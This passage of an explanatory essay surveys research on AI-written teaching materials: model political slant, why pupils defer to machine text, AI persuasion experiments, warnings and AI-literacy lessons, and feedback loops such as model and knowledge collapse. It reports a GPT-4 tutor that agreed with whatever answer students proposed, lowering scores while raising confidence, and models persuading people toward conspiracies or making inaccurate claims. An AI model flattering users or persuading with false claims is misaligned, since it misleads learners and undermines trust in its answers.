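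These rules apply to federal purchases, not to schools. They could still affect pupils if companies adjust a model to win government contracts and then sell the same model to everyone else.

### What neutrality would mean

People who agree that teaching materials should be neutral can still disagree about whether a particular page is neutral. Sun Media cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only the right-leaning view. This looks like a clear latent slant if the issues were open questions, but a one-sided answer could be correct on any issue the evidence had settled.

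The argument for balance is that schools should not steer pupils on open questions, and that balance can be tested. Amayuelas and colleagues used a method from Anthropic that compares how much a model helps with matching requests for and against a position. A judge model found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The method is attractive to a school system whose parents disagree because the tester doesn't need to know which side is right.

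For the same reason, the method can't detect when one side deserves less help. Ortu and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model treated a scholarly account and a propaganda version as equally valid, and nearly 45% of Grok-3-mini's failures were of this kind. A page that gave equal weight to both sides on whether a famine happened would mislead pupils. Amayuelas's climate requests, however, were about environmental policies, not whether the planet is warming, and it seems reasonable to expect balance on those policies.

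Others would put accuracy first and accept whatever political lean results. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models' left-leaning answers may partly reflect academic consensus, as well as the liberal tilt of much online text. If so, forcing a model to the political center could make some of its answers worse. But experts' agreement about facts doesn't settle what a society should value, and a model trained on their writing may pick up their values along with the facts. Accuracy is also no basis for choosing between the two summaries of the mill strike, since both are accurate.

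Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is possible. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs openly competing viewpoints rather than one that is supposedly neutral. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists* quotes their proposal that regulators require companies to be open about design choices that could affect a model's ideology. A pupil who knows that a page takes the workers' side can allow for that, at least if she is old enough and knows what the owners might reply.

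A model's slant is harder to disclose than that of a newspaper with a known editorial line, because the same model can lean different ways depending on the wording and language of the request. A general label such as "leans left" would therefore be wrong for many pages. A note on each page about its own choices would be more useful. For example, a page about a mill could state that it concentrates on the workers' experience and says little about the mill's finances. A model can write such a note, but it may leave out a slant that it also failed to avoid in the page itself.

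The epistemic criterion that Hand defends resolves part of the dispute by requiring accuracy on settled questions and balance on open ones, but it leaves the choice of facts to the writer. A fair page on the mill strike would include the fall in orders, the shooting, the broken windows and the settlement. The case for also mentioning that the mill closed two years later depends on whether the closure was connected to the strike. If historians disagreed about that, the page could report both the closure and the disagreement.

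## Why learners defer to machine-written text

A fourteen-year-old who reads that Germany declared war on Russia on August 1, 1914, can check it only against other texts, which she also has to trust. Pupils learn nearly everything in history and a good deal of science by being told, which philosophers call learning from testimony. Since pupils can't check most of these claims themselves, they have to judge whether the source is competent and honest. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance.

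Even young children prefer to learn from people who have been right before, according to research reviewed in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*. But a pupil can use a source's past accuracy only if she has seen its earlier claims and knows enough to tell which were right. The paper argues that children also judge how much speakers know by how informative they are. This makes sense with people, because someone who knows little about Sarajevo soon runs out of things to say about it. But a language model can fill a page with specific details about any town, whether or not they are right.

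### Good and bad reasons to trust a handout

A pupil might trust a model-written handout because the school gave it to her, because the model has usually been right, because the page reads well, or because nobody with an obvious stake in what it says seems to have written it.

The school's endorsement is a good reason to believe a page if the school would have stopped a false one. Suppose a careful teacher lets through 99% of true statements and 20% of false ones. Her approval then raises the odds that a statement is true about fivefold. If a teacher who only skims the page lets through as many true statements but 95% of false ones, the odds barely change. The pupil sees the same page either way, so she can't tell how much to trust the endorsement.

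Students seem to rely on machine-written text. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave computer science students at a Canadian university a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment. Many seemed to trust it mainly because their instructors had approved it, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

A good record on similar questions is probably the best reason to defer to machine-written text. A pupil who has seen a chatbot get fifty dates right has some evidence about its accuracy on dates, but very little about whether it weighs the causes of a war fairly.

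Fluent, confident wording used to be at least weak evidence of knowledge, because people who understand a subject tend to explain it more clearly. A model usually writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, so its fluency is almost no evidence that it is right. Readers can still find that fluency convincing. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) mentions children who accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical.

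The lack of an author with visible interests is also a poor reason to defer to machine-written text. A page about strikes from a mill owners' association would make most teachers suspicious, but a chatbot's page might not, even though the chatbot's training or hidden instructions could bias it the same way. Psychologists call the assumption that machines are objective the machine heuristic.

People may be losing this assumption, at least about chatbots. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot, and told some of them it was a human. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 percentage points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by about 7 among those who knew it was an AI, who also rated it as less neutral. But in *Dialogues with large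 language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the label made no meaningful difference in conversations about conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about health, or that they have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. An AI label also made no clear difference to how much people remembered of a history text.

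### The same words in different formats

People judge the same text differently depending on how it is presented. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants saw or heard short texts on general knowledge, half of which contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. The wording was the same whether the text was presented as an online encyclopedia entry, a chatbot's answer appearing as if it were being typed, or a voice assistant's reply.

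In both experiments, people distinguished accurate texts from faulty ones better when they read the encyclopedia than when they listened to the voice assistant. They also did better with the encyclopedia than with the typed chatbot answer in the second experiment, but the difference in the first was not statistically significant. Brand names made no difference, so people weren't simply reacting to the reputations of ChatGPT and Wikipedia.

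Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer difference among 405 Polish adults. Each person rated two true and two false health texts from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible). One false text claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need drugs for it.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
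|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format affected ratings of the false texts but not the true ones. Since the forum did even worse than the chatbot, the problem may be the conversational format and not AI. But the formats also differed in other ways. The forum post's username suggested medical expertise, and the article had a photograph.

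A printed handout looks more like an encyclopedia entry than a conversation. If these results apply to pupils, a class should notice errors somewhat more easily on paper than in a chatbot's live replies. But the adults in both studies knew their task was to judge credibility, which most pupils aren't doing when they read a worksheet.

### What warnings do

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, 199 students answered a hard multiple-choice question about databases by themselves, then could revise their answers with the GPT-4 tutor's help. The tutor was bad at this question, partly because it tended to agree with whatever answer a student suggested. Scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while students' confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Before the experiment, these students had rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7, which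 suggests that people can follow a chatbot's advice even when they distrust chatbots in general.

For about half the students, every reply from the tutor ended with a reminder to check it. Their scores fell by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). This is promising for such a simple measure, but the result is uncertain and comes from one question in one course. Showing students the tutor's full instructions did not protect their scores, but it limited the rise in their confidence.

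Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tried a similar notice with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. The pupils practiced algebra with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes, while the rest saw one that only asked them to read carefully. The warning led pupils to request more hints from Maddox, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but they made about as many errors as the others. Maddox never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch one.

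Changing how a chatbot writes may help more. Li's group tested two changes after finding that learners reported only about 15% of a statistics chatbot's errors. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that shorter answers helped people detect errors of logic but did not make them consult other sources more often. When a chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed.

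The mixed result makes sense because if a chatbot always sounds unsure, its tone doesn't help students tell which answers are wrong. Some of Bo and colleagues' students asked for something more useful, such as citations or a percentage confidence for each answer. These would help only if the citations were real and answers given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

### How children judge AI

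Children do not automatically prefer a machine. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Nearly all (98%) chose a doctor over a chatbot, and 60% chose an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot. Some gave quite sophisticated reasons, such as that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but can't have experiences of its own.

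Accuracy seems to matter more to children as they grow older. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found that three-year-olds noticed which informants were accurate but hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds followed the accurate robot. Older children also consider more than accuracy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children who built their own chatbots thought trustworthiness depended on several design choices working together.

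But a child needs to know the subject to recognize an accurate answer. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils work with a robot that ran on ChatGPT. Most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and pupils who answered the math questions correctly were better at it. This supports Li's earlier advice to use chatbots for revision, not for first explanations. The children in Murugavel and Girouard's study could choose between a chatbot's page and a doctor or a grown-up, but pupils in class rarely get that choice because a grown-up gives them the page.

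### Persuasion in conversation

The strongest evidence that text from a model can change minds comes from conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to the Science Media Centre, fact-checkers judged 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. In this case, deferring to the model mostly made people's beliefs more accurate. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also persuade people in the other direction, so the method doesn't depend on the model's position being true.

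*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much 19 models could change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults across 707 issues. The comparison most relevant to teaching materials is between a conversation and a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than its messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and the conversations by about 10, so most of the immediate effect didn't require a conversation. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of their effect remained.

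The effect shrinks further over a school year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including world champion debaters. But among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed down because people learned specific facts against them, while people keep hearing new arguments about policy from friends and the news.

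Both sets of experiments suggest that models persuade largely by supplying a lot of information. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Like the children, adults seem to take a large amount of information as a sign of knowledge.

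In these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, whereas a teacher preparing a handout normally asks for an explanation. Unlike a handout, a model in conversation can also respond to a person's objections, and there is no teacher present who might disagree with it. On the other hand, a pupil may have to learn the handout for a test and may meet the same framing again the next week. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people can't screen out false claims than of how far a school reading will change anyone's opinions.

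### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A model can also shift opinions without presenting an argument. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, some of whom wrote with an autocomplete tool that researchers had secretly biased for or against social media. Those who used the tool were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

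*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions again moved towards the views the AI tool suggested, and most people were unaware of its bias. The topics included the death penalty and standardized testing, and the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The researchers had expected warnings to help, as they had in some research on misinformation.

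Assigned reading probably influences learners less than AI writing suggestions do. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves. Psychologists have long known that stating a view can make someone more inclined to hold it, and someone who only reads an argument hasn't stated it.

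Worksheets can blur this distinction, because many ask pupils to finish a sentence. A prompt such as "The alliance system turned a local quarrel into a world war because ..." requires a pupil to argue for one explanation in her own words, whether or not she has considered another. Such an exercise, if written by a model, would plausibly influence her more than the reading above it, though none of these experiments tested one.

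### Whether it is rational to defer

There is a good argument that pupils are right to defer. Suppose that 1% of the statements in their materials are false, and that a pupil feels suspicious about 60% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones. When a statement strikes her as wrong, the chance that it really is false is

0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.06

When a learner doubts the page, it is correct about 94% of the time. If she has no time to investigate, she will have more true beliefs if she ignores her doubts. Pupils have always deferred to textbooks for much the same reason, and a pupil who refused to would learn very little.

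But deferring can be rational and still do harm. One problem is that an average error rate doesn't show where the errors are. A model with an average error rate of 1% might have a rate of 0.1% for the dates of famous battles and 20% for the history of the pupil's own town, in prose that reads exactly the same. If 20% of the statements about her town are false, her doubts about them are right 60% of the time, and she should act on them. She can't do this unless she knows that the model is weaker on local history. An unreliable textbook can mislead her in the same way, though a reviewer can at least inspect it beforehand.

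The argument also applies only to settled questions. On an open question, such as who was to blame for the war, the model's good record on facts gives a pupil little reason to adopt its emphasis.

Deference can also deprive a class of information. With the same numbers, about 18 pupils in a class of thirty would feel suspicious of a false statement, but only about three would feel suspicious of a true one. Each pupil's doubt is weak evidence, yet a teacher who asked for a show of hands could usually tell the two kinds of statement apart. If every pupil sensibly ignores her own doubts, the teacher learns nothing. (Shared gaps in the class's knowledge would make a real show of hands less reliable.)

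People quite readily give up their own judgments when an AI disagrees with them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They switched to the AI's answer about 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with changing their answer 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

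The remaining worry is that pupils who always defer will get worse at judging for themselves. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone right after, they did worse by week four than at the start, mostly because they missed more fake ones. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. People tended to do better alone later when the chatbot had asked them questions instead of giving them the answer, which suggests the harm depends on how a school uses the tool.

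### Lessons that show pupils a model's mistakes

Some schools now try to reduce deference by showing pupils what AI gets wrong. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a world map. The map labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". Bickerstaff recommends the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much. Charleston's course for pupils also covers research studies invented by AI and advises pupils to verify every factual claim AI gives them. In Utah, the state's AI education specialist has led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in its public schools.

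Pupils may not learn the right lesson from the map. They may conclude that AI mistakes look like "Sopth", when the mistakes most likely to mislead them look like ordinary teaching. A pupil who later gets a perfect map from a better model may also decide that the problem is solved. Verifying everything is sound advice but hardly practical for a unit with 200 factual statements, so pupils also need to learn which statements are worth checking.

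To find out whether a lesson works, researchers have to test pupils on true statements as well as false ones. For example, a class might believe 90% of true statements and 70% of false ones before the lesson. If those figures fall to 70% and 50%, the pupils have become more suspicious but no better at telling truth from error. If they fall to 88% and 40%, the pupils' judgment has improved. Gecker and Bynum's article describes no such test, and counting how many pupils say they trust AI less would not distinguish the two results.

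Some evidence suggests that general warnings mainly lower trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot argued for the consensus among academic economists. People who had first read a strong warning that it was biased against their political party changed their minds 28% less than people who had read no warning. They also argued back more and said they trusted AI less, and this suspicion protected their misconceptions. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also cite a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. More suspicion could easily make the beliefs of such readers less accurate.

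Exercises that let pupils check the answer for themselves look more promising. *AI just keeps guessing* uses puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids. A child who has found the rule can see where the model's reasoning goes wrong without taking an adult's word for it. Similarly, once a class has studied the outbreak of war from several sources, a history teacher could hand out a model's page on it and ask what is wrong or missing. Helal and colleagues' results suggest that pupils would be much better at this after the unit than before it.

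## Long-run effects on a society's beliefs

Most experiments on AI-written text last between a few minutes and a few months, while a society's beliefs change over decades. Some researchers worry that effects too small to notice in one class could build up if people who learn from AI models later write the text that trains new ones.

### The feedback loop

The argument is that pupils absorb some of what they read in teaching materials written by models, and later write text of their own, which developers use to train new models. The new models then write materials for the next pupils, repeating any slant or loss of variety in the earlier materials.

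| Step | What researchers have observed | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Models write materials | Many teachers and some publishers use them | They supply much of what pupils read |
| Pupils absorb the content | Textbooks can change beliefs, and short AI-written texts can shift adults' opinions | Ordinary handouts do the same to pupils over years |
| Pupils write new text | Words that models favor have become more common in adults' writing and speech | Former pupils pass on beliefs as well as words |
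| New models learn from it | Training on other models' output can make a model lose variety | Developers don't filter out or outweigh this text |

Nobody seems to have followed a single belief through all four steps. The evidence for the last step comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that models lose the rarer content of the original data when developers train them indiscriminately on model-written text. They call this model collapse. But developers can choose their training data more carefully and keep using text that people wrote before chatbots existed.

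The loop through schools is also slow. A fourteen-year-old who reads a handout about 1914 this week may not publish anything about the war for ten years, if ever. Adults who write for the web could close the loop much faster, even without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a model whose search results contain its own earlier answers, and finds that the model's responses become less varied. The paper points out that a person can cause a similar problem by asking ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writing an article based on the list. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article. Writers who all rely on Google's top results do something similar, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

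### A small model of variety

A simple model shows what shared materials could do to the variety of beliefs. Imagine that we can place each pupil's opinion about Germany's share of the blame for the war on a numerical scale, and that

belief = s × common material + (1 − s) × an older person's belief + fresh variation

Here s is the weight of the material that every pupil shares, the older person is a random member of the previous generation, and the fresh variation has a variance of 1. Variance measures how spread out the beliefs are. The common material adds nothing to it because it is the same for everyone, so

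new variance = (1 − s)² × old variance + 1

The variance settles at 1 / (1 − (1 − s)²), where s is the weight of shared material. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower this long-run variance from 2.78 to 1.33, or by about half.

Most of this loss happens in the first generation after the change, when the variance falls to 1.69. It then falls to 1.42 in the second generation and 1.36 in the third. It never falls below 1, because each generation adds some variation of its own. A small change in s has a fairly small long-run effect. If s rose from 0.20 to 0.22, the variance would eventually fall by 8%, to 2.55.

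A state textbook is also common material, so if a country's textbook already has a weight of 0.5, replacing it with a single AI model of the same weight leaves the variance at 1.33.

Rival models could restore the lost variety. If half the pupils used one company's model and half used another's, and the two sets of materials were 4 units apart, the variance at s = 0.5 would be 2.67 instead of 1.33. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the general idea. But a gap of 4 units is more than twice the pupils' initial standard deviation, and different companies' models often give similar answers. People who want to be distinctive could also restore the variety, but they would have to roughly double the fresh variation in each generation.

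The model also assumes that pupils blend the two influences. If each pupil instead accepted only one, choosing the common material with probability s, the long-run variance would be 1/s. Variety would still fall as s rose, with a variance of 5 at s = 0.2 and 2 at s = 0.5.

### When AI answers are cheaper than a wider search

Pupils in this model can't choose where they get their information. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models people who can. The truth is a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Each of 25 people can pay full price for a random sample from the whole distribution (like searching an archive), pay less for an AI sample from only the middle (like reading a two-paragraph summary), or learn nothing.

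The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and people earn more when their own sample brings it closer to the truth. They can therefore notice when rare knowledge has become valuable and look for it. Even so, public knowledge ended farther from the truth when AI was cheaper. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an exact match with the truth, the final distance was 0.09 with no AI discount, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount.

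These results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the distribution. When it leaves out only what is more than two standard deviations away, the effect is minimal.

The results also depend on new generations mistaking existing public knowledge for everything there is to know, and searching only within it. Without this mistake, the tails became thinner but public knowledge didn't keep narrowing. Pupils who have read only short AI summaries of history might well make this mistake. They are less likely to make it if a teacher tells them that the archives contain much more, or if they have read two historians who disagree.

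### How people and models could lock in a false belief

People can also become too sure of something false. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model people who each estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect evidence. Left alone, they would all get closer to the truth as they gathered more evidence. But they also consult an AI that learns from their beliefs. Someone whose estimate is too high gets an answer that partly reflects her own opinion, and she treats it as independent support. She becomes more confident and the AI learns from that confidence, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

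Qiu and colleagues give the AI's trust in each person a weight λ₁ and each person's trust in the AI a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If there are n people, they never settle on the truth when

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. The weights probably shrink as the group grows, so the condition isn't certain to hold even with millions of users. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/n and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. People would then have to treat the AI's answers as more certain than the AI's stated confidence. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI can work out without copying people. Qiu and colleagues recognize both as forces against lock-in.

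In one simulation, GPT-4.1 nano played both 100 people and an authority that summarized their opinions and that they kept consulting. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions ended up near one extreme. Because the same small model played every role, the result may reflect how that model follows instructions more than how people behave.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of ChatGPT conversations with about 167,000 users, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as one would expect if new versions learned from users and then narrowed users' ideas further. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, the result on their main measure could have been due to chance (p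 = 0.07), and they describe the evidence as early-stage. Users' messages also don't always reflect their beliefs, since a student may ask about the death penalty only to write an essay.

### Two economic models of shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe how good AI advice could stop people producing the knowledge that everyone relies on. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Someone who studies her own problem gains specific knowledge and adds a little to the general knowledge that others use, but she ignores this benefit to others when deciding how hard to study. If an AI gives her good personal advice, she studies less, and society gains less new general knowledge to replace what goes out of date.

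In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone benefits from AI advice at first. But if the advice is accurate enough, and people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. The model sets the burden of effort e at e^α/α, and general knowledge, once it is very low, keeps falling if α − 1 is less than 1/4. That condition holds only if a 1% fall in the reward for studying reduces studying by more than 4%.

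That is a very strong response, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure whether people respond this strongly. It also argues that their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in one version of their model, and some general knowledge then survives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model never overlap. Real pupils learn from teachers and grandparents, who keep what they know when AI improves.

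In this model, the damage comes from AI that gives personal advice, while better ways of sharing general knowledge always make people better off. The model is therefore less of an argument against AI-written handouts than the paper's title suggests, because a page about the outbreak of war in 1914, for example, is mostly general knowledge. A chatbot that answers a pupil's homework question so that she doesn't have to think about it is closer to the harmful kind of AI.

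*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop more directly. In the model, people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they know and with the output of an AI that learns from the whole population. They always end up agreeing, even without the AI, so the model addresses whether they agree on the right answer, not whether AI makes their beliefs less varied.

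For example, suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and any two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. In the model, the majority's evidence then has about 76% of the influence on the final belief, although it should have only 67%. An AI that retrains quickly on what people currently believe learns this imbalance and feeds it back to them. The paper proves that if retraining is fast enough, almost no way of weighting the two groups' text reliably helps across a range of plausible societies. With slower retraining, some weightings help.

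In this model, everyone becomes better informed if specialized AIs each learn about a subject from the group with first-hand evidence on it. Replacing them with one general AI makes people worse informed about at least one subject. This is a reason not to replace local authors with a national school chatbot for the history of their own region, but it has little bearing on how fractions are taught.

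*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) presents a model of this kind that can lead to growth, stagnation, recovery, repeated ups and downs, or collapse, depending on the conditions. We need data to tell which is likely.

### What has happened to language

Most of the data on whole populations are about language. 刘 describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their articles became more alike in content and style. Comparing articles from before and after the release can't show how much of these changes AI caused.

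AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the growing similarity between scientific papers. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared each of about 26,000 papers with a fixed number of earlier ones, so that the growth of the literature couldn't produce more matches by itself. On average, passages that resembled recent work made up 0.43% of a paper's text in 2015–2020 and 1.34% in 2025. The number of pairs of passages that expressed the same scientific idea also rose, from 155 in 2015–2020 to 459 in 2021–2025. But the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Even in 2025, almost 99% of the text passed the study's rather strict test of originality.

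Similarity also has not risen steadily everywhere. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) measures the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. In 2026, when authors presumably used AI more than ever, it returned to 0.39%.

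Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, measured whether words that AI overuses have become more common in news. For each language, Juzek had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences and picked out the 20 words that it overused most compared with the original writers. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in the news in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while the frequency of words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5%. Changes in the overused words ranged from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian. Changes in which news sites the data covered could explain some of this.

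The model overused words meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages, so writers around the world may be picking up the same habits of wording. But a journalist can start writing that a minister "emphasized" a tax cut, rather than "mentioned" it, without changing her opinion of the tax cut.

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people absorb a model's language, because writing may be copied from a chatbot. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analyzes about 1.4 million podcast episodes and finds that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", have measurably influenced how people talk. But GPT-5 is much less prone to use "delve" than earlier models were. If each new model overuses different words, feedback between models and people can't reinforce the same words for long.

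People who don't use AI may also keep their own style. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) finds that researchers who used GPT moved towards its style after ChatGPT's release, while the writing of those who didn't use it changed less. This could make writing more varied for a while, as the two groups' styles diverge.

### Whether small effects add up

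Small effects add up only if they last until the next one arrives and nothing cancels them. Many fade, though some changes in belief have lasted at least two months with little sign of fading. In the experiments with human debaters, only about 15% of the AI's effect on political opinions was left after 5 to 10 months. If opinions fade at that rate, a pupil who gets the same push every month will eventually level off about three to six times as far from her original view as after a single push, because each new lesson will then only replace what has worn off.

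The same reasoning applies across generations. The earlier rough estimate was that slanted lessons in England would shift trust in officials by 0.035 standard deviations. If new models learned from each generation and added the same slant, the shift after ten generations would be 0.35, which is more than the shift from China's new politics textbooks. But if families, historians and events undid a fifth of the accumulated shift in each generation, it would never exceed 0.035 / 0.2 = 0.175. If they undid half, the limit would be 0.07. Ten human generations is about 250 years, and schools are very unlikely to use models with the same slant for that long.

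A slant can also have less effect because fewer people are left to persuade. Once 90% of pupils believe that the alliance system caused the war, even a very persuasive page can convince at most the remaining 10%.

People can also notice that something they copied is wrong. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, a result from research on cultural evolution. The paradox is that copying, though easier than learning for oneself, needn't leave a population better off in the long run, because what people copy goes out of date. Adding an AI that everyone could copy didn't change this. The population did become better off when people who had copied something that failed then learned for themselves. A farmer whose crop fails can correct a mistake this way, but a pupil who wrongly believes that Germany declared war on Serbia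 is less likely to, because her mistake is unlikely to cause her any trouble.

### The case for optimism

Pupils already have many false beliefs, and some pupils have no good textbook or specialist teacher to correct them. Wide access to clear, mostly accurate explanations could therefore remove more errors than it spreads. If a pupil has 20 false beliefs about a subject, and model-written materials correct half of them while adding 0.34 new ones (the figure from the earlier example of a history unit), the materials correct about 30 errors for every one they introduce. The feedback loop could then help too, because better-informed pupils would later write more accurate text for future models.

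Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Fuller teaching of evolution made Americans more likely to accept it, and conversations with an accurate chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But nobody has measured how many errors a school system corrects and how many it spreads after it adopts AI. A good textbook might also correct 11 of the 20 errors and introduce fewer new ones. Open questions have no single error to correct, so this argument can't show that a loss of disagreement about them would be harmless.

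Cultures may also resist becoming uniform. 刘 reports that the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi argues from the history of globalization that new small cultures keep emerging, even as large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, decline. 刘 adds that people want to be distinctive, and that more and more deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

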